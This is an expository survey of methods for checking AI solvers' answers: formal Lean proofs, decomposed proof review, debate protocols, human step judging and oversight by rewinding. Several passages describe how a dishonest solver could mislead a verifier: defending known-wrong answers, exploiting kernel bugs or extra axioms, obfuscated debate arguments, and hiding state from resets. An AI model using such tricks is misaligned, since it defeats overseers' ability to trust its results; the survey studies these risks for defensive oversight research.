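| Questions | Solver and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
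| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 accepted right answers over four times as often as wrong ones. On the harder exam, it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and questioned only the claims it partly understood. If so, its questions tested the parts of an answer least likely to contain the error.

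In two further tests on GPQA Diamond, the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to defend an answer it knew to be wrong. In the first, the verifier, Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. In the second, Sonnet 4.6 was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep its defense convincing. Haiku 4.5 then accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance. These tests cover only two ways of misleading a verifier, but the soundness guarantee has to hold against all of them.

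## Checking proofs piece by piece, from prose to machine-checked steps

Mathematical proofs suit decomposition unusually well. Each step has premises and a conclusion, so a verifier can check whether the conclusion follows without knowing whether the theorem is true. The verdicts on individual steps are also simple to combine, because correct steps can't make up for a wrong one. A single wrong sign can invalidate a hundred-page proof if the conclusion depends on it.

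### Proofs that a computer checks completely

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says that every step of a formal proof is checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People and AI systems write such proofs as code in a proof assistant, and Lean is the one mathematicians use most. Every Lean proof must pass the kernel, a small program that checks each inference.

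Suppose Lean's library contains the theorem that no even number greater than 2 is prime. A proof that applies this theorem to 10 must supply proofs that 10 is even and that 10 is greater than 2. If either is missing or proves something slightly different, Lean's kernel rejects the step. If every inference passes, the conclusion follows. The kernel can check all this without understanding prime numbers, and the check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

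In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, on large computers, one kernel took about 28 minutes to check the proof. Another accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in the exported proof in just over three minutes.

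Even a very careful language model couldn't reliably check such a proof one piece at a time. If it wrongly rejected one sound part in a million, and its errors were independent, it would reject a correct proof of this size 77% of the time.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. AI systems found several in 2026, and some people worried that an AI asked for a hard proof might exploit a bug instead (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless asked to. Lean's developers recommend checking a proof with several kernels, in the hope that they don't share a bug. One of these, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, as long as the set theory behind that proof is consistent. A bug in the software that compiles con-leche could still cause a wrong verdict. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another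 programming language (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

Complete checking also works on older theorems. Hales's examples include the four-color theorem, about how many colors a map needs if neighboring regions must differ, and the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres.

### What people still have to check

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the points s where the function equals zero. In ordinary language, the formal statement is:

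If the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The first exception covers the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6, …. If someone accidentally let n be any complex number, every s would equal −2(n + 1) for some n. The exception would then cover everything, so the statement would be vacuously true and a kernel would accept a short proof of it.

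The solver didn't choose the statement for this proof. More than a year earlier, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct. Volunteers had put the Mathlib statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

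A proof's assumptions also matter. Lean lets an author add new axioms, so a dishonest solver could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Sutherland confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Other statements take more expertise to check. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. A formal statement has to define every group on the list, including 26 that fit no general pattern, and a mistake in any definition would change the theorem.

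The formal statement may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the paper's main theorem.

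More than half of those papers had no Lean code, and three of these were later retracted because of a sign error. Formal proof is becoming easier to obtain. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. But the formal libraries still lack much of the background that current research relies on, and most proofs are still in prose.

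### Rejecting a proof if any review finds an error

A language model has to judge the steps of a prose proof, and it often misses errors. Taking a majority vote over repeated reviews doesn't help much. If each review has a one-in-four chance of noticing a subtle mistake, most reviews will miss it and the proof will pass. But if the reviews are independent, at least one of twelve will notice the mistake 97% of the time.

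Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, therefore reject a proof as soon as any review finds an error. They tested three versions of this rule:

- The simple version reviews the whole proof several times.
- The chunked version splits the proof into pieces with a fixed maximum number of lines and reviews each piece once. The model sees the whole proof but looks for errors only in its piece.
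- The progressive version reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops after any round that finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven reviews.

The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on 300 graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems. The last column is the average cost per proof.

| Method | Wrong proofs rejected | Right proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
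| One whole-proof review | 68% | 8% | 0.78 | 0.6 cents |
| Twelve whole-proof reviews | at least 82% | 8% to 23% | 0.87 | 7.1 cents |
| Progressive, up to seven reviews | 84% | 14% | 0.85 | 1.4 cents |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong proofs rejected and the share of right proofs accepted. The 68% and the ranges for twelve reviews follow from the published scores, since extra reviews can only add rejections.

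The progressive version scored nearly as well as twelve full reviews at a fifth of the cost. It saves money because one review is enough to reject a proof with an obvious error, and only proofs that pass that review get a closer look. The chunked version spends as much on obvious errors as on subtle ones. Huang and colleagues found that it caught more errors than repeated whole-proof reviews at a similar cost, but its performance varied more across problem sets.

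The strict rule also rejects some correct proofs, though fewer than it would if the reviews were independent. A single review rejected 8% of correct proofs, so twelve independent reviews would together reject 62%. The actual figure was at most 23%, because the reviews kept objecting to the same proofs. When Huang and colleagues read 20 of GPT-5 mini's false rejections under the progressive method, they found that ten pointed to critical errors the human graders had missed, six to minor errors, and four to no real error. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The strict rule therefore suits a verifier that rarely reports nonexistent errors, and the benchmark probably overstates how often strong models reject correct proofs.

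A better verifier can also help a solver revise its work. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without verification. It scored 17 when it revised its proofs in response to twelve whole-proof reviews, and 22 with a progressive check, which used a quarter fewer tokens. These results come from one contest, and the score on one problem fell from 6 to 4 with both kinds of review.

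The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier specifically to identify problems in mathematical proofs for its 2025 system, DeepSeekMath-V2. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek still ran 64 independent reviews of each candidate proof, so solving one Olympiad-level problem could take thousands of calls to the model.

### Rewriting a proof as self-contained modules

Cutting a proof in half by length can separate a lemma from its assumptions. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model rewrite the proof as modules, still in ordinary language, before checking it. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. It also inherits assumptions from the part of the proof that contains it, such as "in this section, let S be a vector space".

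The rewriting can introduce mistakes or fix the original's mistakes without flagging them, so a model compares the new version with the original and corrects any differences. A verifier then checks each module in a separate call. Its input is the module, the module's inherited assumptions, and the premises and conclusions of any other modules that the argument uses. The verifier treats those other modules as proved but must check that their premises hold where the argument uses them.

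In one example, a solver had proved that a set S can't contain both a number d and −d. In a later lemma, the solver treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The two statements sound similar in a long proof, but the module put them next to each other, and the verifier caught the error.

In the next stage, calibration, a model reads all the reports and decides which objections matter. It is told how strict to be, because a typo worth fixing before publication may not be a reason to reject the proof. The whole procedure runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

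Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalization with a model that judged the original proof as a whole. On Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but pseudo-formalization flagged 28% fewer correct steps as wrong.

They also collected 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected 109 errors. Pseudo-formalization found more of these errors than whole-proof judging and raised fewer other objections, but even after eight runs both methods missed roughly 40%. Some of the other objections may have been right, since the authors had listed only the errors they knew about. An objection counted as correct if it named the right lemma or theorem, even if the verifier gave the wrong reason.

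The smallest test was the strictest, because the verifier had to explain what was wrong. It used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, pseudo-formalization found about 16 of the errors (66%) and whole-proof judging found about 13 (54%). Precision was almost the same, at 77% and 76%.

A run of pseudo-formalization takes far more computation than one whole-proof judgment, because it includes rewriting the proof and making a call for each module. Comparing equal numbers of runs therefore favors pseudo-formalization. But on the research problems, extra runs barely improved whole-proof judging, while they raised pseudo-formalization's share from 66% to 71%, so more computation alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

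Some of the benefit came from the rewriting itself. On Hard2Verify, a model that judged the rewritten proof in one call did better than one that judged the original. Checking each original step separately, with or without the full solution in view, did worse than the complete method. Stating the premises of each part seems to help a verifier in a way that splitting the text alone doesn't.

### Confirming each suspected error

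Under a strict rule, one invented error can lead a checker to discard a valuable proof. Nie and colleagues limit this risk with OSVerify (October 2026), which separates finding a possible error from deciding whether it is real. OSVerify is the system behind the cap on false rejections described in the first section.

A model called the proposer first looks for errors in the whole solution. It then splits the solution into two parts, and each of those into two more, unless a part is too simple to divide. Its input always includes the full problem and solution, even when it examines one part. For each suspected error, it names the step and explains why the mistake might invalidate the solution.

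A second model, the validator, also reads the problem and the solution, but it judges only one suspected error at a time. It judges each error 16 times, each time deciding whether the error is not real, real but minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one error receives, and OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong solutions but also rejects more correct ones, so the cap limits how low the threshold can go.

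The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions rejected with false rejections capped at 5%. "Voting" means 16 whole-solution reviews, with a threshold chosen the same way. Nie and colleagues deliberately used older models that couldn't reliably solve the problems themselves.

| Verifier | Problems | Voting | OSVerify | With trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
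| gpt-oss-120b | Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First Proof research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Putnam competition | 58.1% | 82.9% | – |
| GPT-5 mini | Hard2Verify | 82.9% | 85.7% | – |
| GPT-5 mini | First Proof research problems | 42.6% | 60.0% | – |

OSVerify did better in all six comparisons. Simple pessimistic verification, which rejects a solution if it fails any one of 16 reviews of the whole solution, exceeded the 5% cap on the Putnam and First Proof problems with both models.

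The 5% cap is imprecise because the three sets contain only 50, 37 and 35 correct solutions, so it allows two false rejections in the first and one in each of the others. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same solutions they tested. In a more realistic trial, they set the threshold for gpt-oss-120b using 100 other correct solutions to Putnam problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and 2 of the 50 correct ones. Voting needed such a high threshold to meet the target that it rejected nothing. With a looser target of 10%, voting rejected 17 wrong solutions and OSVerify rejected 47.

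The Putnam results may be unusually favorable. The correct solutions are official ones and the wrong ones came from AI systems, so a verifier could partly be responding to differences in style. The trained validator also improved most on these problems. It was rewarded for correctly judging whether suspected errors were substantial, and 62% of the 1,687 suspected errors in its training data came from other Putnam problems. On research problems, training added only about four percentage points.

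Confirming errors takes many tokens. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution, roughly half of them for the validator. But voting was still less effective when given more tokens. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution and the 5% cap, voting rejected 41.4% of the wrong solutions, while OSVerify rejected 86.2%. Confirmation can also improve other methods. When Nie and colleagues added the validator to pseudo-formalization on Hard2Verify, the share of wrong solutions rejected under the 5% cap rose from 89.6% to 94.4%.

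With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues reviewed, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision. An author would want to know about such mistakes, but a verifier that only had to decide whether the theorem was true might be wrong to reject the paper because of them.

### Reading the assembled proof

A proof can fail even if every section passes its own check. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that plans a long proof as a set of sections and records which sections rely on which. Different model calls write the sections, and a reviewer checks each one against its assigned task and the earlier sections it uses. If a section fails, the system rewrites it without discarding the others.

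After all the sections pass, the system reviews the whole document against the original problem. Lin and colleagues list several errors that only this last review may catch. One section may prove a bound for connected networks, and another may apply it to a network in two separate pieces. The letter n may stand for the number of points in one section and the number of links in the next, which changes the meaning of "at most 3n steps". The sections may cover every even number and every odd number above 5, but omit 1, 3 and 5. The final theorem may also be slightly weaker than the one in the problem.

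Lean rejects a proof that applies a theorem without showing that its conditions hold, or that omits a required case. Each symbol in a formal proof refers to one definition, which rules out using it in two senses. Comparing the final statement with the intended one catches a proof of the wrong statement. In prose, a verifier has to check for all four errors deliberately, and it needs access to more than one section at a time.

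Several models independently carry out the final review. One specific, fatal error is enough to reject the proof, even if the other reviewers give general approval. When one section misuses a result from another, the reviewers name both sections. The system can then repair those sections, change the outline, or look for a different approach if the main idea has failed.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 300 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science. An automated grader with access to the published proofs scored the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of the theorems by itself and 54.0% within the system, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the final review.

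In a further test, a second opinion on the whole proof did help. The researchers had two candidate proofs of each theorem, one from a run with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one from a run with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a perfect choice between them would have scored 77.3%. Choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro's own verifier scored 64.7%. The score was 71.0% when Gemini 3.7 Flash instead wrote eight critiques of the other model's complete proof and the system kept that proof if Flash judged it correct in at least five of them. This rule is much more lenient than rejecting a proof after a single objection, but the system only had to choose the better of two proofs.

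## Human judges and answers built to mislead

Most of the decomposed checks described so far used language models or programs as verifiers. People also make mistakes when they judge one part of an argument in isolation, and a solver arguing for a wrong answer can choose parts that make those mistakes more likely.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research organization Ought (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert argued for the claim, even if they thought it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

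Each judge saw one step and no part of the review except the quotations. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Others assumed all the subclaims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. They answered with a probability, and at least four people judged each step. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

The analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones, with about four steps each and 1,552 judgments in total. Judges who saw the claims without any argument gave a median probability of 50%, so they could not tell from the claims alone which were true.

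Several people judged each step, so Ought had to choose which judgment to use and how high it had to be. The results depended heavily on that choice. The counts in the last row are calculated from the published rates.

| A step passes if | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| nearly the lowest judgment is above 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |
| the 25th-percentile judgment is above 50% | 12 of 24 | 9 of 25 |
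| the median judgment is above 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 |

The first rule caught 24 of the 25 false claims, but the researchers chose it after seeing the data. One very doubtful judge is almost enough to reject a claim under this rule, and it also rejected more than half of the true claims.

The rules gave such different results because people disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average judgment was above 50%, even when the expert knew the claim was false.

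One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation made that clear. Under the second rule, judges wrongly accepted nine claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked that key evidence was missing. The second expert could reply only with quotations from the review, which made it hard to show that evidence was missing.

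True claims failed for a similar reason. A review can praise a film over two paragraphs without praising it in any single sentence, so the expert has nothing convincing to quote.

These results show that the combined verdict was unreliable, but not that a whole-answer check would have done better, because nobody judged a complete four-step argument at once. In a shorter version, judges saw quotations directly under the main claim, with no subclaims. With its own best settings, this version accepted 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones, about the same as the longer version. The experts were Ought employees who wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they picked claims that suited the format.

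### An opponent who picks the step

Ought's judges had to check every step. In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, an opponent chooses which step the judge examines.

Suppose Alice says that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to divide her count, and she says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second range, which contains only 11 and 13. Alice divides again and says two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the range from 9 to 12, then the pair 9 and 10, and Alice finally has to say that 9 is prime. The judge checks only that number, and Alice loses.

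The judge has confirmed a few additions and tested one number out of 16. Testing a number chosen at random would have exposed the error one time in 16. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate takes 20 halvings and still ends with a single test. If Alice's total is right, she can answer truthfully at every stage, and Bob never reaches a false statement.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same process might work for code. Bob says a function returns the wrong value for one input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes one call to a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge only has to find out which version the production system runs.

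In both examples the judge follows one path through the argument and ignores the rest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much a judge needs to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, where each step combines two yes-or-no values into one. Bob names a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads only that step's location, its two inputs and its result. This takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation with s steps, or 23 bits for about a million steps.

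This calculation assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the error. Irving and colleagues base their broader case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where that claim holds.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make statements that were each true but misleading together, so the researchers let the opponent dispute, as a separate question, whether the statements supported the conclusion. Another was to say something ambiguous and settle on a meaning later. To prevent this, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that had no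 information about how the debate had continued.

"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" reports no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which the conclusion is wrong and both debaters know it, but neither can find the bad step.

Suppose Alice says that 8,633, the number from the earlier factoring example, is prime. If it were not, some prime below its square root, about 93, would divide it. So she makes 24 claims, one for each of those primes: 2 does not divide it, 3 does not, and so on up to 89. Only the last claim is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97.

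Bob can show that Alice is wrong without finding a factor. If 8,633 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by it would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 7,020. With a number this small, Bob could also try all 24 divisions. For a number with hundreds of digits, this kind of test is still quick, but there is no known fast way to find a factor. Bob would then know that one of Alice's claims is false, but not which one.

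Alice could make the same 24 claims about 8,641, which really is prime, and a dishonest Bob could make the same objection. A judge who checks one random claim would find it true 23 times out of 24 when one claim is false, and every time when all are true. With one false claim in a million, the judge would almost never see a difference.

Small doubts about ordinary judgments can also add up. Suppose an argument has 25 steps, each independently 96% likely to be right. A judge would probably pass every step, but the chance that all 25 are right is 36%. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the largest disagreement over any final step was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Ought's judges disagreed about single steps by far more than that.

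Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring argument to make debate fail, because a judge could learn that failing to find a factor proves little. They worry more about their physics examples, such as a question about icebergs. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying. They give examples but no success rate, so it is hard to say how often another expert would miss the flaw.

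Honest arguments can be as long as misleading ones, so a judge can't reject an argument for its length. According to Barnes and Christiano, a judge can still trust a large argument if it is still small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or if it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Later proposals use similar conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the length of the argument. Alice has to write out every step before Bob replies, so she can't leave a flaw in a part that she never spells out. Bob reads all the steps and names one, and the judge checks only that one. In the factoring example, Alice would have to show all 24 divisions, and Bob would find the bad one by checking them.

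The honest debater is guaranteed a way to win without doing much more work than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

This holds only if the argument is short enough for an AI system to write out in full and people can check every step, given enough time. The debaters must also predict accurately how people would judge each step. The proof assumes those judgments are correct, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that most people would make.

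Some judgments are uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. She has to estimate what share of people would agree that the flaw is clear, say three-quarters. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the flaw is clear, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

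Small errors in many estimates could add up, so this version requires that the probability of the final answer change by at most K percentage points if every estimate is off by one point. The number of human judgments grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. But with the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million judgments even if K were 1. A version of the proof in Lean uses different constants. A practical system would have to accept a much weaker guarantee or find a test that needs fewer judgments.

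### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't require the full argument. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of his error. They repeat this on the subclaim she picked until they reach a question that a person can judge.

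Suppose Alice makes her 24 claims about 8,633 and neither of them can find the false one. Bob gives each claim a probability of 23/24. Alice picks one at random and says that his number is too low. If the claim is true, which happens 23 times out of 24, she gains 1/24. If it is the false one, she loses 23/24. On average she gains nothing:

(23/24 × 1/24) − (1/24 × 23/24) = 0

Bob has defended himself without finding the flaw, because Alice also needed to know where it was.

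The paper proves that a dishonest prover can't do well on average, because for any strategy she uses, there is an estimator with moderately more computing power that limits her winnings to about what her share of right answers earns. It also proves that an honest prover can win against any estimator if she knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cause only small doubts about its conclusion. The paper measures stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × e. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. The argument that 8,641 is prime has 24 subclaims, and one wrong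 subclaim is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 24.

The honest prover's guaranteed reward falls quickly as ρ rises. In a debate of depth 2, it is at least 1/64 when ρ is 4 and at least 1/1,000 when ρ is 10. An honest prover whose only arguments are delicate may therefore be falsely rejected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish a true delicate argument from a false one. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for less exact subclaims.

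An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

The bound on the estimator's work grows at least eightfold with each subclaim added to a split, so Alice could present only a few at a time and would need several rounds for her 24 subclaims. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but it builds that estimator using the true answers, so in practice one would have to be found through training. The guarantees also cover only average rewards over many training questions, so a judge can't use them to tell whether a particular answer is right.

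### Checking a solver without an opponent

All forms of debate need a second system willing and able to oppose the first. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a verifier sometimes needs only one untrusted solver. The main condition is that the result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgments behind it is wrong.

Suppose a solver's report depends on 100,000 such judgments, and its conclusion would still hold if up to 1% of them were wrong. The solver supplies all 100,000 and proves that the conclusion follows from them. If the conclusion is false, more than 1,000 of the judgments must be wrong. A verifier that asks a human expert about 300 of them, chosen at random, then has less than a 5% chance of missing every error. The real protocols are more complicated, because one judgment can determine which question comes next, and the solver must not be able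 to change its answers once it knows which ones the verifier will check.

Without such a condition, no efficient method can work for every task. If a conclusion depends on each of 100,000 unpredictable judgments, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues argue that conclusions based on human judgment should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. They also argue that asking several people each question can make the conclusions more robust.

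Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by having the verifier save and restore an AI model's state. The verifier asks a question, resets the model and asks the next one, so no answer can depend on the other questions. The result must again be robust to a small share of wrong judgments. An honest solver always convinces the verifier of a right answer, while a dishonest one, however much computing power it has, succeeds with a wrong answer at most a third of the time. Repeating the check lowers that figure. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the reset doesn't erase.

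In a test where a small image classifier supplied the judgments, the verifier asked for about 76 of them, while the largest computation used 67 million. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. So few random checks can make the chance that low only if the result stays correct even when about 30% of the judgments are wrong, and few research reports would stay correct with that many errors.

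### Whether people recognize a flaw when someone points to it

All these protocols end with a judge who has to recognize a bad step. That ability is an assumption of the theory, but experiments with people have given mixed results. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in two early studies with human debaters, one with a single turn and one with two.

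*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a more encouraging trial from October 2026. People answered questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one expert argued for an answer with no opponent, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

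The trial was small, with percentages that are consistent with 92 judgments, 38 of them correct before the debate and 53 after. The people who saw debates also started about ten points lower than the others, so part of their improvement may be due to chance. The rise in accuracy on related subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could also be due to chance.

Weaker AI judges didn't benefit in that trial, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate improved their scoring of answers from stronger models. In the 2026 study, the second debater critiqued the answer and didn't have to argue for a false one, which is closer to how a verifier would use debate.

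A critic can also help without a full debate. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. At the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, AI systems reviewed submitted papers alongside people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a follow-up survey in which some respondents valued the AI reviews for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked. These opinions don't show how many of the reported mistakes were real.

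A model's help can also mislead people. Zhang and colleagues describe a fact-checking study in which a model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Human judges took part in both debates and sessions with a single advocate. Many errors in the single-advocate sessions occurred because the advocate hid the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to bring up.

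Finding a flaw and recognizing one that someone else points out are different skills, and an experiment can measure them separately. The reviewers in *Tampered ML* (2026) see two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one with a deliberately added flaw, and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw is and judge whether it is real and important. The researchers use the second step to confirm that their flaws are fair, but the same procedure could test the worry that some flaws are too subtle for people to recognize even when shown them.

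Recognizing an error doesn't always change the verdict either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI system's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. But they rarely revised their own ratings, whether the AI system's ratings were right or wrong. A critique can therefore show someone a flaw without changing the final decision, unless the procedure requires a verdict on each objection.

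## Decomposed checking compared with solving the task again

Solving the task again doesn't need sub-questions or a rule for combining their answers. How well it works depends on how often the second attempt is right and how often it repeats the solver's mistake.

### What a matching answer proves

Let p be the probability that the second attempt is right. The verifier rejects a right answer from the solver if the second attempt is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. It accepts a wrong answer only if the second attempt arrives at the same wrong answer.

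Suppose the solver and the verifier are each right with probability p. If their errors are independent, two wrong answers may still match, say one time in ten. If they share errors, then when the solver is wrong, the verifier might repeat the mistake 80% of the time, make a different mistake 10% of the time and find the right answer 10% of the time. Jin and colleagues measured a similar repeat rate, 79%, on medical images.

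| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, independent errors | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| p = 0.5, shared errors | 10% | 80% | 53% |
| p = 0.95, independent errors | 5% | 0.5% | 99.97% |
| p = 0.95, shared errors | 0.5% | 80% | 96% |

Shared errors lower the false rejections because the second attempt now fails mostly on questions that the solver also got wrong.

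On the hard task, re-solving either discards half of the right answers or accepts most of the wrong ones. On the easy task, it discards few right answers whether the errors are independent or shared, and a matching answer is almost certainly right if they are independent. With shared errors, re-solving catches only one wrong answer in five, but few answers are wrong.

Questions that require long web searches can be harder than the hard case here. GLM-4.5 answered at most 27% of BrowseComp questions correctly in one attempt. If it checked answers by solving the questions again, and its errors were independent, it would reject at least 73% of correct answers.

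The number of possible answers also affects how often solving the task again catches errors. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the verifier accepts a wrong answer whenever its own attempt fails. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) proves that if a verifier commits to its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it accepts wrong answers no more often than it fails to solve the questions they came from.

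### How often models share mistakes

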